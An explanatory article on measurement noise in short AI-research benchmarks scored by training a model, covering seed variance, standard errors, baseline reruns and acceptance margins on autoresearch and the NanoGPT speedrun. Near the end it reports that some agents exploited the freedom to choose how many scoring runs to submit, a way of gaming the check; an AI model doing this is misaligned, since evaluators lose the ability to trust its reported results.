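# Seed noise and best-of-k reporting in short AI research tasks scored by training a model

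## How a short training run becomes a research score

In several tests of AI research ability, an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs on its own) receives some graphics processors (GPUs), a time limit and a working script that trains a small model. The agent edits the script. At the end, someone runs the edited script to train a model briefly. The agent's score is one number from that run, which may be the model's prediction error (its loss), its accuracy, the number of training steps or the training time.

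The score is less reliable than it looks, because the same script gets a different score each time it trains and the same agent submits a different script each time it starts over. The following terms distinguish these two sources of variation. An attempt is one complete run of an agent on a task, from the starting code to a final submission. A scoring run is one training run of the submitted code, done to score it. The baseline is the unchanged starting code, or its score, and a submission counts as progress only in comparison with it. A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training data.

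Task designers can choose what to score. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) measures how many minutes a language model takes to reach a target loss. An image-recognition task in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) also measures training time, but only for models that reach 96% accuracy; agents reduced that time from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds. The prompt in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) offers credit for reducing both time and loss, with a reduction of about 20 seconds worth the same as a 0.001 reduction in loss.

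### Two running examples

The simpler example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a public code repository that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It splits the work over three files. The first prepares the data and evaluates the model, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights), and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains plain-language instructions written by a human.

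Each experiment trains for exactly five minutes of clock time on one GPU, not counting start-up. The evaluation code then computes validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better, and counting per byte keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the model's vocabulary. If the number falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else. The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight. The loop has no separate final scoring run, so an edit's score comes from the same run the agent used to decide whether to keep it.

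The other example is based on a human competition, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), in which people try to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The validation text comes from FineWeb, a collection of web text. The target comes from an earlier training script by Karpathy, which took 45 minutes to reach it. By early 2025, contributors could reach it in about three minutes. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, averaged over the held-out text. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27.

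Most of what follows concerns this competition's optimizer track, Track 3. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on it for two weeks in spring 2026. Under the rules described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the 124-million-parameter model and the data stay fixed, and competitors may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, with no limit on clock time. Each step processes 524,288 tokens and then updates the weights once, according to *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026), so a 3,200-step run processes about 1.7 billion tokens.

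Even with those rules in place, a "step count" can mean two things. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the evaluation script stops training at the first step where the loss is 3.28 or lower, and that step is the score. A lucky seed therefore lowers the score directly. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger experiment from August 2026, the agent commits to a number of steps, trains eight times on fixed seeds, and gets credit for that number if the average final loss is below 3.27859. This step count has no noise in it, but whether a borderline claim passes depends on luck.

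The baselines also differ. The hypothesis-tree task starts from 3,325 steps, and Prime Intellect starts from 3,290. The public leaderboard had accepted the same code Prime Intellect used at 3,250 steps, but the company set a higher figure because it applied a stricter check. A result forty steps better than the baseline can therefore be a real gain or no gain, depending on whose baseline it is.

### Why the runs are short

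The runs are short mainly to save compute. An agent that improves code by trial and error needs many trials, and Karpathy, whom Fortune (2026) quotes, wrote that agents can work in this way on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". In the spring experiment, Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 training runs in about 14,000 GPU-hours. That averages 1.4 GPU-hours per run, though some runs stopped early, so a full run takes somewhat longer. Larger models soon make this many runs impractical. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026), a human-run comparison of optimizers, trains a 772-million-parameter model for 120,000 steps in a single run. Repeating every configuration on new seeds would have taken too much compute, so the paper checked the noise on a 125-million-parameter model. When a run takes five minutes, compute is hardly a constraint. *SignMuon*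 (2026) tested 48 configurations on three seeds each, and all 144 runs took twelve GPU-hours in total.

Short runs on standard hardware also let other people check a result. Zhao and colleagues reran the human records on their own machines before comparing any agent with them, and got nearly the same times. Karpathy's five-minute rule makes such checks harder because a faster GPU fits more training into five minutes. Karpathy concedes that scores from different machines are therefore not comparable. Step counts avoid this problem, since a slow machine takes the same number of steps as a fast one.

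Then there is the comparison with people. The speedrun comes with a dated series of human records, each with its code, and this gives agents' scores a natural unit. Zhao and colleagues hand the agent one record and measure how much of the distance to the next record it covers:

fraction of speedup recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record took 10 minutes, the new one took 8 and the agent's version takes 9, the fraction is 0.5. Prime Intellect does the same with steps. Its baseline is 3,290 steps and the latest human claim is 2,600, so an agent closes a tenth of the 690-step gap for every 69 steps it saves.

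The budget that keeps runs short also limits how often anyone repeats them. A night of autoresearch has room for a hundred ideas with one run each or thirty-three ideas with three runs each, and the standard loop uses one run each. Repeating a whole attempt takes far more compute than repeating a scoring run. Prime Intellect gives each agent eight GPUs, so one day uses 192 GPU-hours, enough for well over a hundred scoring runs, and some of its attempts lasted more than a week. The company therefore started at least three attempts for most models, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one, which makes the published figure a best-of-k result, the highest of several attempts. (It calls these attempts "seeds", but they are not training seeds.) Other groups face similar costs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, capped each of six agents at five days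 and $10,000 on the clock-time version of the speedrun.

### Four places where chance enters

The scoring run is the most obvious source of chance. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, write the score of one run as F(a) + ε, where F(a) is the unobserved true score of code a and ε is a random error that averages zero. The training seed accounts for most of ε, but the same code on the same seed still gives slightly different losses because GPUs do not perform their arithmetic in exactly the same way every time. Dozens of agents in Prime Intellect's experiment discovered this. A limit on clock time adds more variation because runs can complete different numbers of training steps. Zanolini and Le ran a version of autoresearch on a small desktop computer, where five minutes is enough for only 20 steps, and one of their runs completed 19.

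Anyone who compares two scores and ignores ε is assuming that training the same code twice would give the same score. The remedy is to check by training the same code twice, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, compares to calibrating a ruler by measuring one object twice before concluding that two objects differ in length.

The score also depends on the evaluation data, because a model's loss on a finite sample of text is not quite its loss on all text of that kind. The speedrun uses 10,485,760 tokens. Autoresearch has a setting for the amount, which Karpathy advises people with small computers to turn down. Extra scoring runs do not reveal this sampling error, since they all use the same text. The error matters for a claim that the new code trains better models of web text in general, but not for the speedrun's own goal, which Jordan defines as assigning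 a high enough probability to those particular tokens. Most of the error cancels in a comparison because the baseline is scored on the same text, but some remains if that text happens to suit one version more than the other.

The agent's attempt also varies. A language model samples its output randomly, so the same agent may start with a different idea each time, and an early success or a misread result can steer days of work. Measuring this variation requires new attempts, since retraining the final submission doesn't reveal it. In Prime Intellect's experiment, two attempts by the same model in the same set-up typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

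Finally, the score depends on the choice of task. An agent that is good at tuning optimizers may be mediocre at cleaning data, and each running example is a single task, so neither can show this difference. Zhao and colleagues average over 19 tasks, which helps, but all 19 come from the same speedrun.

An example with invented numbers shows how the four add up. Suppose the baseline needs 3,000 steps, and enough people have rerun it that the luck in its runs averages out. An agent's submission needs 2,760 steps in its single scoring run, 8% fewer than the baseline. The table removes one piece of luck at a time.

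| Source of chance | What happened this time | Saving once that luck averages out |
|---|---|---|
| (measured score) | 2,760 steps against 3,000 | 8.0% |
| Scoring run | An unlucky seed hid 1.5 points | 9.5% |
| Evaluation data | The text happened to suit the new code, worth 0.5 points | 9.0% |
| Attempt | The agent hit on a good idea early, worth 3 points | 6.0% |
| Choice of tasks | Optimizer work suits this agent, worth 2 points | 4.0% |

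The right figure depends on what it will be used for. An engineer who wants to use the code needs the 9%, even though the agent was lucky to find that code. Someone who plans to give the agent the same task again should expect 6%. A claim about the agent's skill at this sort of research should be based on the 4%. One attempt and one scoring run give only the 8%, which is not the right figure for any of these purposes.

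### Mean, standard deviation and standard error

The other scores are estimated by repeating the measurement and averaging, and three statistics describe the result. In its optimizer comparison, *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* reports final losses of 3.354, 3.348 and 3.348 for a 125-million-parameter model trained with a standard optimizer on three seeds.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of runs, here 3.350. The standard deviation measures how far a single run typically is from the mean. The calculation squares each run's distance from the mean (0.004, −0.002 and −0.002), adds the squares, divides by one less than the number of runs, and takes the square root. The result is 0.00346, or roughly 0.003.

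The standard error describes how far the mean itself is likely to be from the value that endless repeats would give. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

standard error = standard deviation / √n

With three runs, the standard error is 0.00346 / 1.73, or 0.002. More runs shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, because they don't make training less random. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, so halving it for an eight-run check on the speedrun would take 32 runs, or about 45 GPU-hours instead of 11.

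The formula works for attempts and tasks as well as for seeds, provided that n counts the unit the question is about. Suppose an agent makes three attempts and each submission gets eight scoring runs. For estimating what the agent usually achieves, n is the 3 attempts, not the 24 training runs. If the three submissions save 90, 120 and 180 steps, the mean is 130, the standard deviation is about 46 and the standard error is about 26. A thousand more scoring runs of the same submissions would barely change that standard error. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test in which agents speed up existing programs, applies the same principle to tasks. It recomputes its averages on random redraws of its 32 tasks, keeping all the attempts at a task together, to find out how much the averages depend on the choice of tasks.

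## Measuring the noise of the unchanged baseline

Scoring noise is the variation in score between scoring runs of identical code, so estimating its standard deviation requires repeated runs. The baseline is the obvious code to repeat because it exists before any agent starts work and every later comparison depends on it. The spread of its repeated scores gives a first estimate of the noise. The baseline's published score can't replace these runs because it may come from a lucky one.

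### Varying one source at a time

The experimenter freezes the code, data, software versions and machine, then trains the baseline in several sets of runs, allowing different things to vary in each set.

| Set of runs | What changes from run to run | What the spread contains |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed every time | Nothing on purpose | GPU arithmetic, plus machine speed if there is a time limit |
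| New initial weights | The seed for the weights | Initial weights and everything in the row above |
| New data order | The seed for the data order | Data order, GPU arithmetic and machine speed |
| Everything new | Both seeds | All the scoring noise on this machine |
| Another day or machine | Both seeds and the hardware | All of it, plus differences between machines |

Independent sources add up as variances (squared standard deviations):

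total variance = variance from initial weights + variance from data order + variance from GPU arithmetic and machine speed

Subtracting variances can then isolate one source. If reruns of one seed have a standard deviation of 5 and runs with new initial weights have a standard deviation of 13, the initial weights alone contribute a standard deviation of √(13² − 5²), or 12. Sources can also interact. For instance, some initial weights may do badly only with certain data orders, and then the total variance is not the sum of the separate variances. The standard deviation from the set with both seeds new is the one to use for judging submissions, because that set is closest to what happens when somebody else trains the code.

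It helps to find out first what the seed controls. When Zanolini and Le trained a version of autoresearch on an Apple Mac mini, a new seed changed the initial weights but not the data order. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a new seed changed both, so "three seeds" means a different experiment in each paper.

Reruns with the same seed differ because of rounding. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer kept only four digits, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 1,000, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first would give 1,001. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. Every training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the differences accumulate and the runs diverge.

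On the speedrun, Prime Intellect found this drift to be much smaller than the variation between seeds. The company deliberately didn't tell the agents about the drift, but they discovered it in 42 of about 100 attempts. It did give them an estimate of the overall noise, which was slightly too high. In 62 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on that estimate, and these attempts cluster near the top of the results. That could mean that measuring noise helps, or just that stronger models check more things.

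Measuring the error from evaluation data takes no extra training. The experimenter computes one trained model's loss on each document in the evaluation text, then divides the standard deviation across documents by the square root of the number of documents. Documents are a better unit than tokens because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style. As a rough minimum, if the losses on single tokens had a standard deviation of 3, the speedrun's 10,485,760 evaluation tokens would give a standard error of 3 / 3,238, or 0.0009. Cutting the evaluation text to a quarter of its size to suit a small computer would double that error.

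How many runs are enough? A standard deviation from a handful of runs is itself very uncertain. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the 95% interval for the true value is the measured value times these factors:

| Number of runs | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 1.3 |

Three runs can show that a score is noisy, but they are too few to estimate well how noisy it is. Twenty is a sensible target where runs take little compute, and going from twenty to forty improves the estimate much less than going from five to ten.

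### Five-minute runs on a small computer

Zanolini and Le trained a 50-million-parameter baseline on their Mac mini for 20 steps, or 2.6 million tokens. They tried three edits, alone and in combination: halving the batch (the amount of text per step), halving the depth setting, which in this code also makes the model narrower, and doubling one learning rate. They ran the baseline on five seeds and each of the seven recipes with one or more edits on three, for a total of 26 runs. The standard deviation pooled over all eight recipes was 38 thousandths of a bit per byte (38 millibits). The baseline's standard deviation was much lower, at 12.2 millibits.

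They then trained four of the recipes again on ten new seeds each, and the same pattern appeared.

| Recipe | Standard deviation over ten seeds (millibits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.1 |
| Half the batch | 34.8 |
| Half the depth | 44.9 |
| Both | 111.9 |

An edit can therefore change the noise as well as the score, in these runs by as much as ten times, which seriously limits what can be learned about a submission from baseline runs. Before these forty runs, Zanolini and Le predicted that halving both settings would help by clearly more than the sum of the two separate gains. The extra benefit was 70.7 millibits, with a 95% interval from −13.5 to 154.8, so the prediction failed. The standard error was 3.6 times what they would have expected from the baseline's noise. The separate gains, 96.6 millibits for the batch and 373.7 for the depth, were still large enough to detect.

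Even the baseline's standard deviation is less certain than the figure of 11.1 suggests. Twenty baseline runs with different initial weights had a standard deviation of 14.0. The authors also trained a copy of the code twenty times with one variable renamed, which performs exactly the same computation. All forty runs together had a standard deviation of 16.3, so the renamed copy's must have been about 18.

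The data order could well add nothing to the noise, although the one comparison between sources of noise suggests that it does. Twenty baseline runs with varied data order had a standard deviation of 18.5 millibits, compared with 14.0 when the order was fixed. If the initial weights varied in those twenty runs too, the data order seems to contribute √(18.5² − 14.0²), or about 12 millibits, nearly as much as everything else combined. But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two standard deviations runs from 0.83 to 2.10, and the runs with varied order came from a later session. The renamed copy also had about the same spread as those runs, even though its data order was fixed.

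In a run this short, changing the data order also changes which documents the model learns from, because the run reads only a small part of the dataset. If the run read the whole dataset once, a new order would only rearrange the same documents.

### Small differences in loss, large differences in steps

Prime Intellect's rule for accepting speedrun records implies that the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013. The average loss over eight runs has to beat the target by 0.00141, and the company puts the chance of passing by luck alone at roughly one in a thousand. If the averages are normally distributed, one in a thousand falls more than 3.09 standard errors below the mean, so the standard error is about 0.00141/3.09, or 0.00046. Multiplying by √8 gives the standard deviation for a single run.

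That is 0.04% of the loss, which sounds negligible until it becomes a number of steps. Late in training the loss falls very slowly, so it takes many extra steps to make up a small difference:

standard deviation in steps ≈ standard deviation in loss / fall in loss per extra step

The baseline takes 3,250 steps on the public leaderboard and 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter check, which gives a rough estimate of how much each added step lowers the final loss. If the stricter check's additional 0.00141 in loss explains all 40 steps, each step lowers the loss by about 0.000035. One standard deviation of the final loss is then equivalent to about 37 steps, or 1.1% of the run, so the relative noise is almost thirty times larger in steps than in loss. The leaderboard applies its own statistical rule, so the two thresholds probably differ by less than 0.00141. In that case, each step lowers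 the loss by less, and the noise in steps is larger.

Some real discoveries improve the result by fewer than 37 steps. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the most successful model in Prime Intellect's experiment, gained 31 steps late in its attempt by retesting an old idea.

Mengye Ren's Outerloop study, also from November 2026, provides a check on this estimate. According to Zanolini and Le, Ren trained the unchanged code of a benchmark modelled on the speedrun 693 times. Ren estimates that a check with one seed and a required gain of 64 steps would credit about one useless change in seven. On a normal curve, one result in seven lies more than 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation of the measured gain is about 60 steps. If the check compares one new run with a well-measured baseline average, all of that variation comes from the new run. If it compares two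 single runs, each has a standard deviation of about 42 steps. Both figures are in the same range as the 37 steps for the speedrun, although the benchmarks are not identical.

Noise in steps is also lopsided. Because the loss curve keeps flattening, a run that ends slightly above the target needs more extra steps to reach it than a run that ends equally far below the target saves. The slope also depends on the scoring rule. If a script stops training at the first step where the loss reaches 3.28, the relevant slope is that of the run's own loss curve. If an agent commits to a number of steps in advance, the relevant slope is how much the final loss falls when the whole run, including its learning-rate schedule, is slightly longer. An experimenter can measure this second slope by training the baseline at two lengths, such as 3,200 and 3,400 steps, with several seeds each.

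### Why two fine-tuning studies disagree about seeds

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) has its own noise measurements, and two from the summer of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos teach models to reason in Greek. They report scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for one configuration on three seeds, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They judge this to be roughly twice the error from the choice of 1,000 test questions, which they estimate at ±3.4 points. This comparison is loose. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the matching standard deviation is 1.7 points, and the training variation is about two and a half times as large. But with only three runs, the confidence interval for the 4.4-point standard deviation is 2.3 to 28 points.

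A month earlier, Sahu and Pandey (2026) found in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* that the seed had little effect. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites by clicking, using screenshots as input, and measured what caused the variance in its success rate. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance and evaluation for almost none. The choice of training data accounted for 48% on the hardest task, and differences between otherwise identical runs made up most of the rest.

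Much of the conflict comes from what each study counted as seed variation. The three Greek runs all used different seeds, so the 4.4 points include any variation that would have appeared between runs with the same seed. Sahu and Pandey separated that variation from the effect of changing the seed. Together, the two account for about half of the variance on their hardest task.

The Greek study also kept its training examples fixed, so the choice of data could not add to the noise. Sahu and Pandey deliberately varied the data, which came from recordings of the model working on a website. One recording may contain a clear example of the mistake that needs correcting while another doesn't. Results from a set as large as the Greek study's 59,107 reasoning examples would probably depend much less on which examples it included.

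The seed can account for a small share of the variance and still add a lot of noise if the total variance is large. On the hardest task, Sahu and Pandey report a standard deviation of 0.26 from the data. If that is 48% of the variance, the total standard deviation is about 0.38, for a success rate between 0 and 1. A seed share of 10% would still amount to 12 percentage points, nearly three times the 4.4 points in the Greek study. The seed may therefore matter more in Sahu and Pandey's study, which found it unimportant, than in the Greek study.

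The evaluation figures aren't comparable either. The ±3.4 points reflect the chance that a different 1,000 questions would have been easier or harder. But Sahu and Pandey's websites return to an identical state before every trial, so little varies when the same model repeats a task.

In both studies, the bad runs scored far below the others. The weakest Greek run scored 35.6 on logic, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others, and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. On a task where Sahu and Pandey's model had to click a particular filter button, the success rates on five seeds were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. Ten runs on their hardest task seemed to fall into two groups, with about a 30% chance of a run landing in the failing group. A standard deviation describes such results poorly, so it is better to report every score.

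The running examples keep the dataset fixed, as the Greek study does, but their scores should be less noisy. A slight change in the model changes a loss averaged over millions of tokens only slightly, but it can make a success rate jump by moving a click off a button. This may also explain why reruns on one seed differ so little on the speedrun and so much on the websites.

In some tests the agent itself picks the training data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents search a public library for data to improve small language models in five subjects. When the same agent ran twice, only 24% of the datasets chosen in either run were chosen in both. Wang and colleagues repeated each configuration of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on three training seeds, and ran another agent, CheetahClaw, once per base model. They report their main results as means without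 standard deviations. Averaged over all subjects and base models, Claude Code gained 2.3 points and Codex 0.6. If single runs varied as much as in the Greek study, the mean of three would have a standard error of 2.5 points, larger than many of the changes in individual subjects. The overall averages should be steadier, but without the standard deviations it is hard to tell whether Codex's 0.6 points is a real gain.

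### Do shorter runs give noisier scores?

There appear to be no published measurements of one recipe's seed noise at several run lengths, either for autoresearch or for the speedrun, and Zanolini and Le did not test longer training. Longer runs would plausibly be less noisy, because a longer run trains on more data and has time to recover from a bad start.

Comparing the two examples does favour the idea. The speedrun's standard deviation is 0.0013 natural-logarithm units per token. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits, and dividing again by the four or five bytes in a typical token gives about 0.4 millibits per byte. The Mac mini's baseline varied by 11 to 18.5 millibits per byte, about 30 to 45 times as much. But besides the number of steps, the speedrun also has a larger model, processes about four times as much text per step, and uses different data and hardware.

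In Zanolini and Le's own runs, the pattern is reversed. Of the four recipes they repeated, the baseline completed the fewest steps and was the least noisy. The other three halved the batch, the depth or both, which allowed 38 to 133 steps in the same five minutes. These results don't show that extra steps cause noise, because a smaller batch makes each update more erratic and a smaller model may respond differently to the same learning rate.

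Longer runs might not make comparisons easier, even if they reduce the noise in the loss. Two recipes with very different losses after 20 steps may have similar losses after 3,000, so the difference to be detected can shrink along with the noise. The noise measured in training steps can also grow as the loss curve flattens. Suppose training four times as long halves the standard deviation of the loss, from 0.004 to 0.002, but reduces the fall in loss per step from 0.0002 to 0.00005. The noise then doubles from 20 steps to 40.

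The useful quantity is the size of a known improvement divided by the seed noise, measured at each training length. An experimenter could train the baseline and one improved version for 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes, using twenty seeds for each version at each length and adjusting the learning-rate schedule to the length. That would take 50 hours on one GPU.

### What a small machine changes

Under a time limit, a small delay can reduce the number of training steps a run completes, and each lost step is a larger share of the training on a slow machine. One of Zanolini and Le's baseline runs completed 19 steps instead of the usual 20, so it lost 5% of its training. On a machine that completes 1,000 steps in the same time, one missing step would be a loss of 0.1%. Logging the number of steps beside each score makes the effect visible. Fixing the number of steps would remove the effect, but then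 an edit that makes each step faster would not improve the score.

Which edits work best also depends on the machine's speed. Halving the model's depth was the best of the three edits on the Mac mini, where the baseline has time for only 20 steps. On a GPU fast enough to train the full-sized model properly, the same edit could easily make the result worse. Running more seeds on the Mac mini would not reveal this.

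When the score is a time, any change in machine speed changes the score. The agents on the image-recognition task cut training time by 4.6%. If the machine ran 2% slower while the submission was being timed, almost half of that gain would be hidden. Alternating runs of the baseline and the submission on the same machine spreads slow periods over both.

How many repeats are feasible depends mostly on the number of GPUs. Zanolini and Le's forty runs took 3.9 hours on one desktop computer. At the speedrun's average of 1.4 GPU-hours per run, twenty baseline runs take 28 GPU-hours, which is three and a half hours on eight GPUs but more than a day on one. Ren's 693 runs would take about 970 GPU-hours at that rate, or six weeks on a single GPU. Industrial training jobs are harder to repeat. In *MLE Agents* (2026), where agents improve large recommendation systems, the median job took 3.54 hours,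 so twenty baseline runs in a row would take almost three days.

Hardware also affects the agent's attempt, before any scoring run starts. The best measurements of this effect come from coding tests, in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six computing resource settings. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded the recommended amounts, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

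Crashes explain only part of that. With up to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than noise because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The additional memory made new approaches possible, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic saw a smaller effect on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, where five times the memory added 1.54 points.

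These differences are not scoring noise, because every attempt on the small machine faces the same limit and averaging more attempts does not remove its effect. Anthropic gave no separate result for training tasks, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The method would still work for them. An evaluator would give the agent plenty of processors and memory, reduce them until its results start to get worse, and set the limits just above that point for every agent in the comparison. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used the method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

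## Deciding whether one submission beats the baseline

Once the noise is known, an evaluator can work out how large a gain luck alone might produce. In the simplest plan, the evaluator trains the baseline and one submission m times each, on separate seeds, and compares the two averages once. The submission passes if its average beats the baseline's by at least a chosen amount, called the acceptance margin. The evaluator has to set the plan before the runs, because the error rates below hold for a single comparison of one submission. An agent that keeps resubmitting to the same check gets many more chances to pass by luck.

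### How far apart identical code can score

If a single score has a standard deviation of σ, the average of m scores has a variance of σ²/m. Luck in the baseline's runs distorts the comparison as much as luck in the submission's, so the two variances add:

standard error of the difference = √(σ²/m + σ²/m) = σ√(2/m)

A null change is an edit that cannot affect the true score, such as renaming a variable. Its measured gain is pure error, so with normal errors

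chance of accepting a null change = 1 − Φ(margin / standard error)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable lands less than x standard deviations above its mean.

| Margin, in standard errors | Null changes accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% |
| 2.33 | 1% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% |

Zanolini and Le simulate a check that compares three runs of the submission with three of the baseline and requires a margin of 30.9 millibits per byte. They set σ to 37.9, the noise pooled over all their recipes. The standard error of the difference in means is then 37.9 × √(2/3), or 30.9. The margin equals one standard error, so the check accepts 16% of changes that have no real effect.

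The share of accepted changes that are null depends on what people submit, and it can be higher than the 16% false-acceptance rate. In one of the streams that Zanolini and Le simulate, 60% of candidates are null changes, 25% truly gain 20 millibits, 10% gain 60 and 5% gain 150. About 319 of every 1,000 candidates in that stream would pass the three-run check, and 95 of those 319, or 30%, would be null changes.

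### Renaming a variable

The standard autoresearch loop is laxer, since it keeps any edit whose single run improves the score. Zanolini and Le tested this kind of check on a null change, renaming the variable t_start to t_begin. They ran the renamed version twenty times and compared each run with a fresh run of the original. The renamed version scored better in 8 of the 20 comparisons. The 95% interval for the true rate is 19% to 64%, which includes the 50% that the formula gives for a margin of zero. In those eight comparisons, the renamed version beat the original by 10.6 millibits on average, and a reader could not tell from that figure that the edit had no effect.

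Zanolini and Le also pooled the same runs into six comparisons, with three runs a side and the 30.9-millibit margin. The renamed version passed none of them. Six comparisons are too few to establish a rate, but the result fits the 1% that theory predicts. This code's noise was only 16.3 millibits, which made the margin 2.3 standard errors. At another noise level, the same margin lets through 16% of null changes, so it is hard to judge how strict a check is from its margin without knowing σ.

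By Ren's estimate, about one useless change in seven would pass the Outerloop check, even though it requires a gain of 64 steps and so looks stricter than autoresearch's. Because the check uses a single seed, the required gain is close to one standard error (about 60 steps), as in the 16% example. The rate could be lowered to 1% by raising the required gain to about 140 steps with one seed, or by keeping it at 64 steps and averaging over five seeds.

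### How many runs a real gain needs

A strict margin also rejects real improvements. If the true gain is μ, the chance of acceptance is Φ((μ − margin) / standard error), so a submission whose true gain equals the margin is rejected half the time. In the three-run example, the check accepts a true gain of 60 millibits 83% of the time and a true gain of 20 millibits 36% of the time.

An evaluator who wants both a low false-acceptance rate and a good chance of detecting a gain of μ needs μ to be large enough to cover both. Write z₁ for the number of standard errors in the margin and z₂ for the number by which μ must exceed the margin. For an 80% chance of detection, z₂ is 0.84. Then μ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/m), and solving for m gives

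runs on each side = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / μ²

At σ = 37.9 and 80% detection, rounding up, the requirement is as follows.

| True gain (millibits) | Runs a side, 5% false acceptance | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 20 | 45 | 73 | 112 |

The number of runs needed depends far more on the size of the gain than on the strictness of the check. Lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the runs by two and a half, while a gain one third as large needs nine times as many. An agent that has already found the large improvements soon reaches gains too small to verify one at a time with the runs it has.

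The formula treats σ as known. If the evaluator estimates σ from the same few runs, the margin must be wider because that estimate is uncertain. With three runs each for the submission and the baseline, and equal noise in both, a 1% false acceptance rate requires a margin of 3.75 estimated standard errors instead of 2.33.

### The eight-run rule

The speedrun's optimizer track compares a submission with a fixed target. The agent commits to a number of steps, and the check tests whether the code's true average loss at that length is below 3.28. The target has no noise, so the standard error is σ/√m, without the factor of 2. Prime Intellect requires the average of eight runs to be below 3.27859. If the threshold were 3.28, code whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass half the time. The margin of 0.00141 lowers that chance to roughly one in a thousand. The earlier estimate of 0.0013 for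 σ comes from that figure.

The product 0.00141 × √8 is almost exactly 0.004, so the company probably began with a general rule that the average of m runs must beat the target by 0.004/√m. Under that rule, a single run would have to beat the target by 0.004.

A results file called *Leaderboard*, which a group of agents shares for the same track, uses 0.005 instead, so a single run must finish below 3.275. For several runs it prints the condition (3.28 − average) / √n < 0.005. This is surely a mistake, because any code that misses the target makes the left side negative and so passes. Multiplying by √n instead of dividing, and reversing the inequality, gives the sensible rule (3.28 − average) × √n > 0.005. This rule matches the single-run figure, and for eight runs it requires an average below 3.27823, which is slightly stricter than Prime Intellect's threshold.

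The required margin shrinks as the number of runs grows, so an entrant can qualify with a lower step count by doing more runs. In the May experiment, an agent monitoring progress for Prime Intellect listed a 2,950-step result with 31 runs and a margin of 0.00439, and a 2,949-step result with eight runs and a margin of 0.00446. Both margins are just above 0.004, so they have probably already been multiplied by √n, which would mean the first average beat 3.28 by only 0.0008 and the second by 0.0016. Both results are legitimate evidence if the entrant fixed the number of runs beforehand. Some agents in earlier experiments exploited the freedom to choose that number, which is one reason the company later fixed it at eight.

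The stricter bar partly explains why the baseline moved from the public leaderboard's 3,250 steps to 3,290. But Prime Intellect describes its margin as close to the leaderboard's own rule, so the rules alone probably don't explain all forty steps. Luck in the leaderboard's runs may explain some of them. One standard error of an eight-run average is 0.00046, which equals about 13 steps if each added step lowers the loss by 0.000035, as estimated earlier.

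At the same rate, an agent must claim about 17 more steps to pass nine times in ten than to pass half the time. Step counts under this rule are therefore slightly pessimistic.

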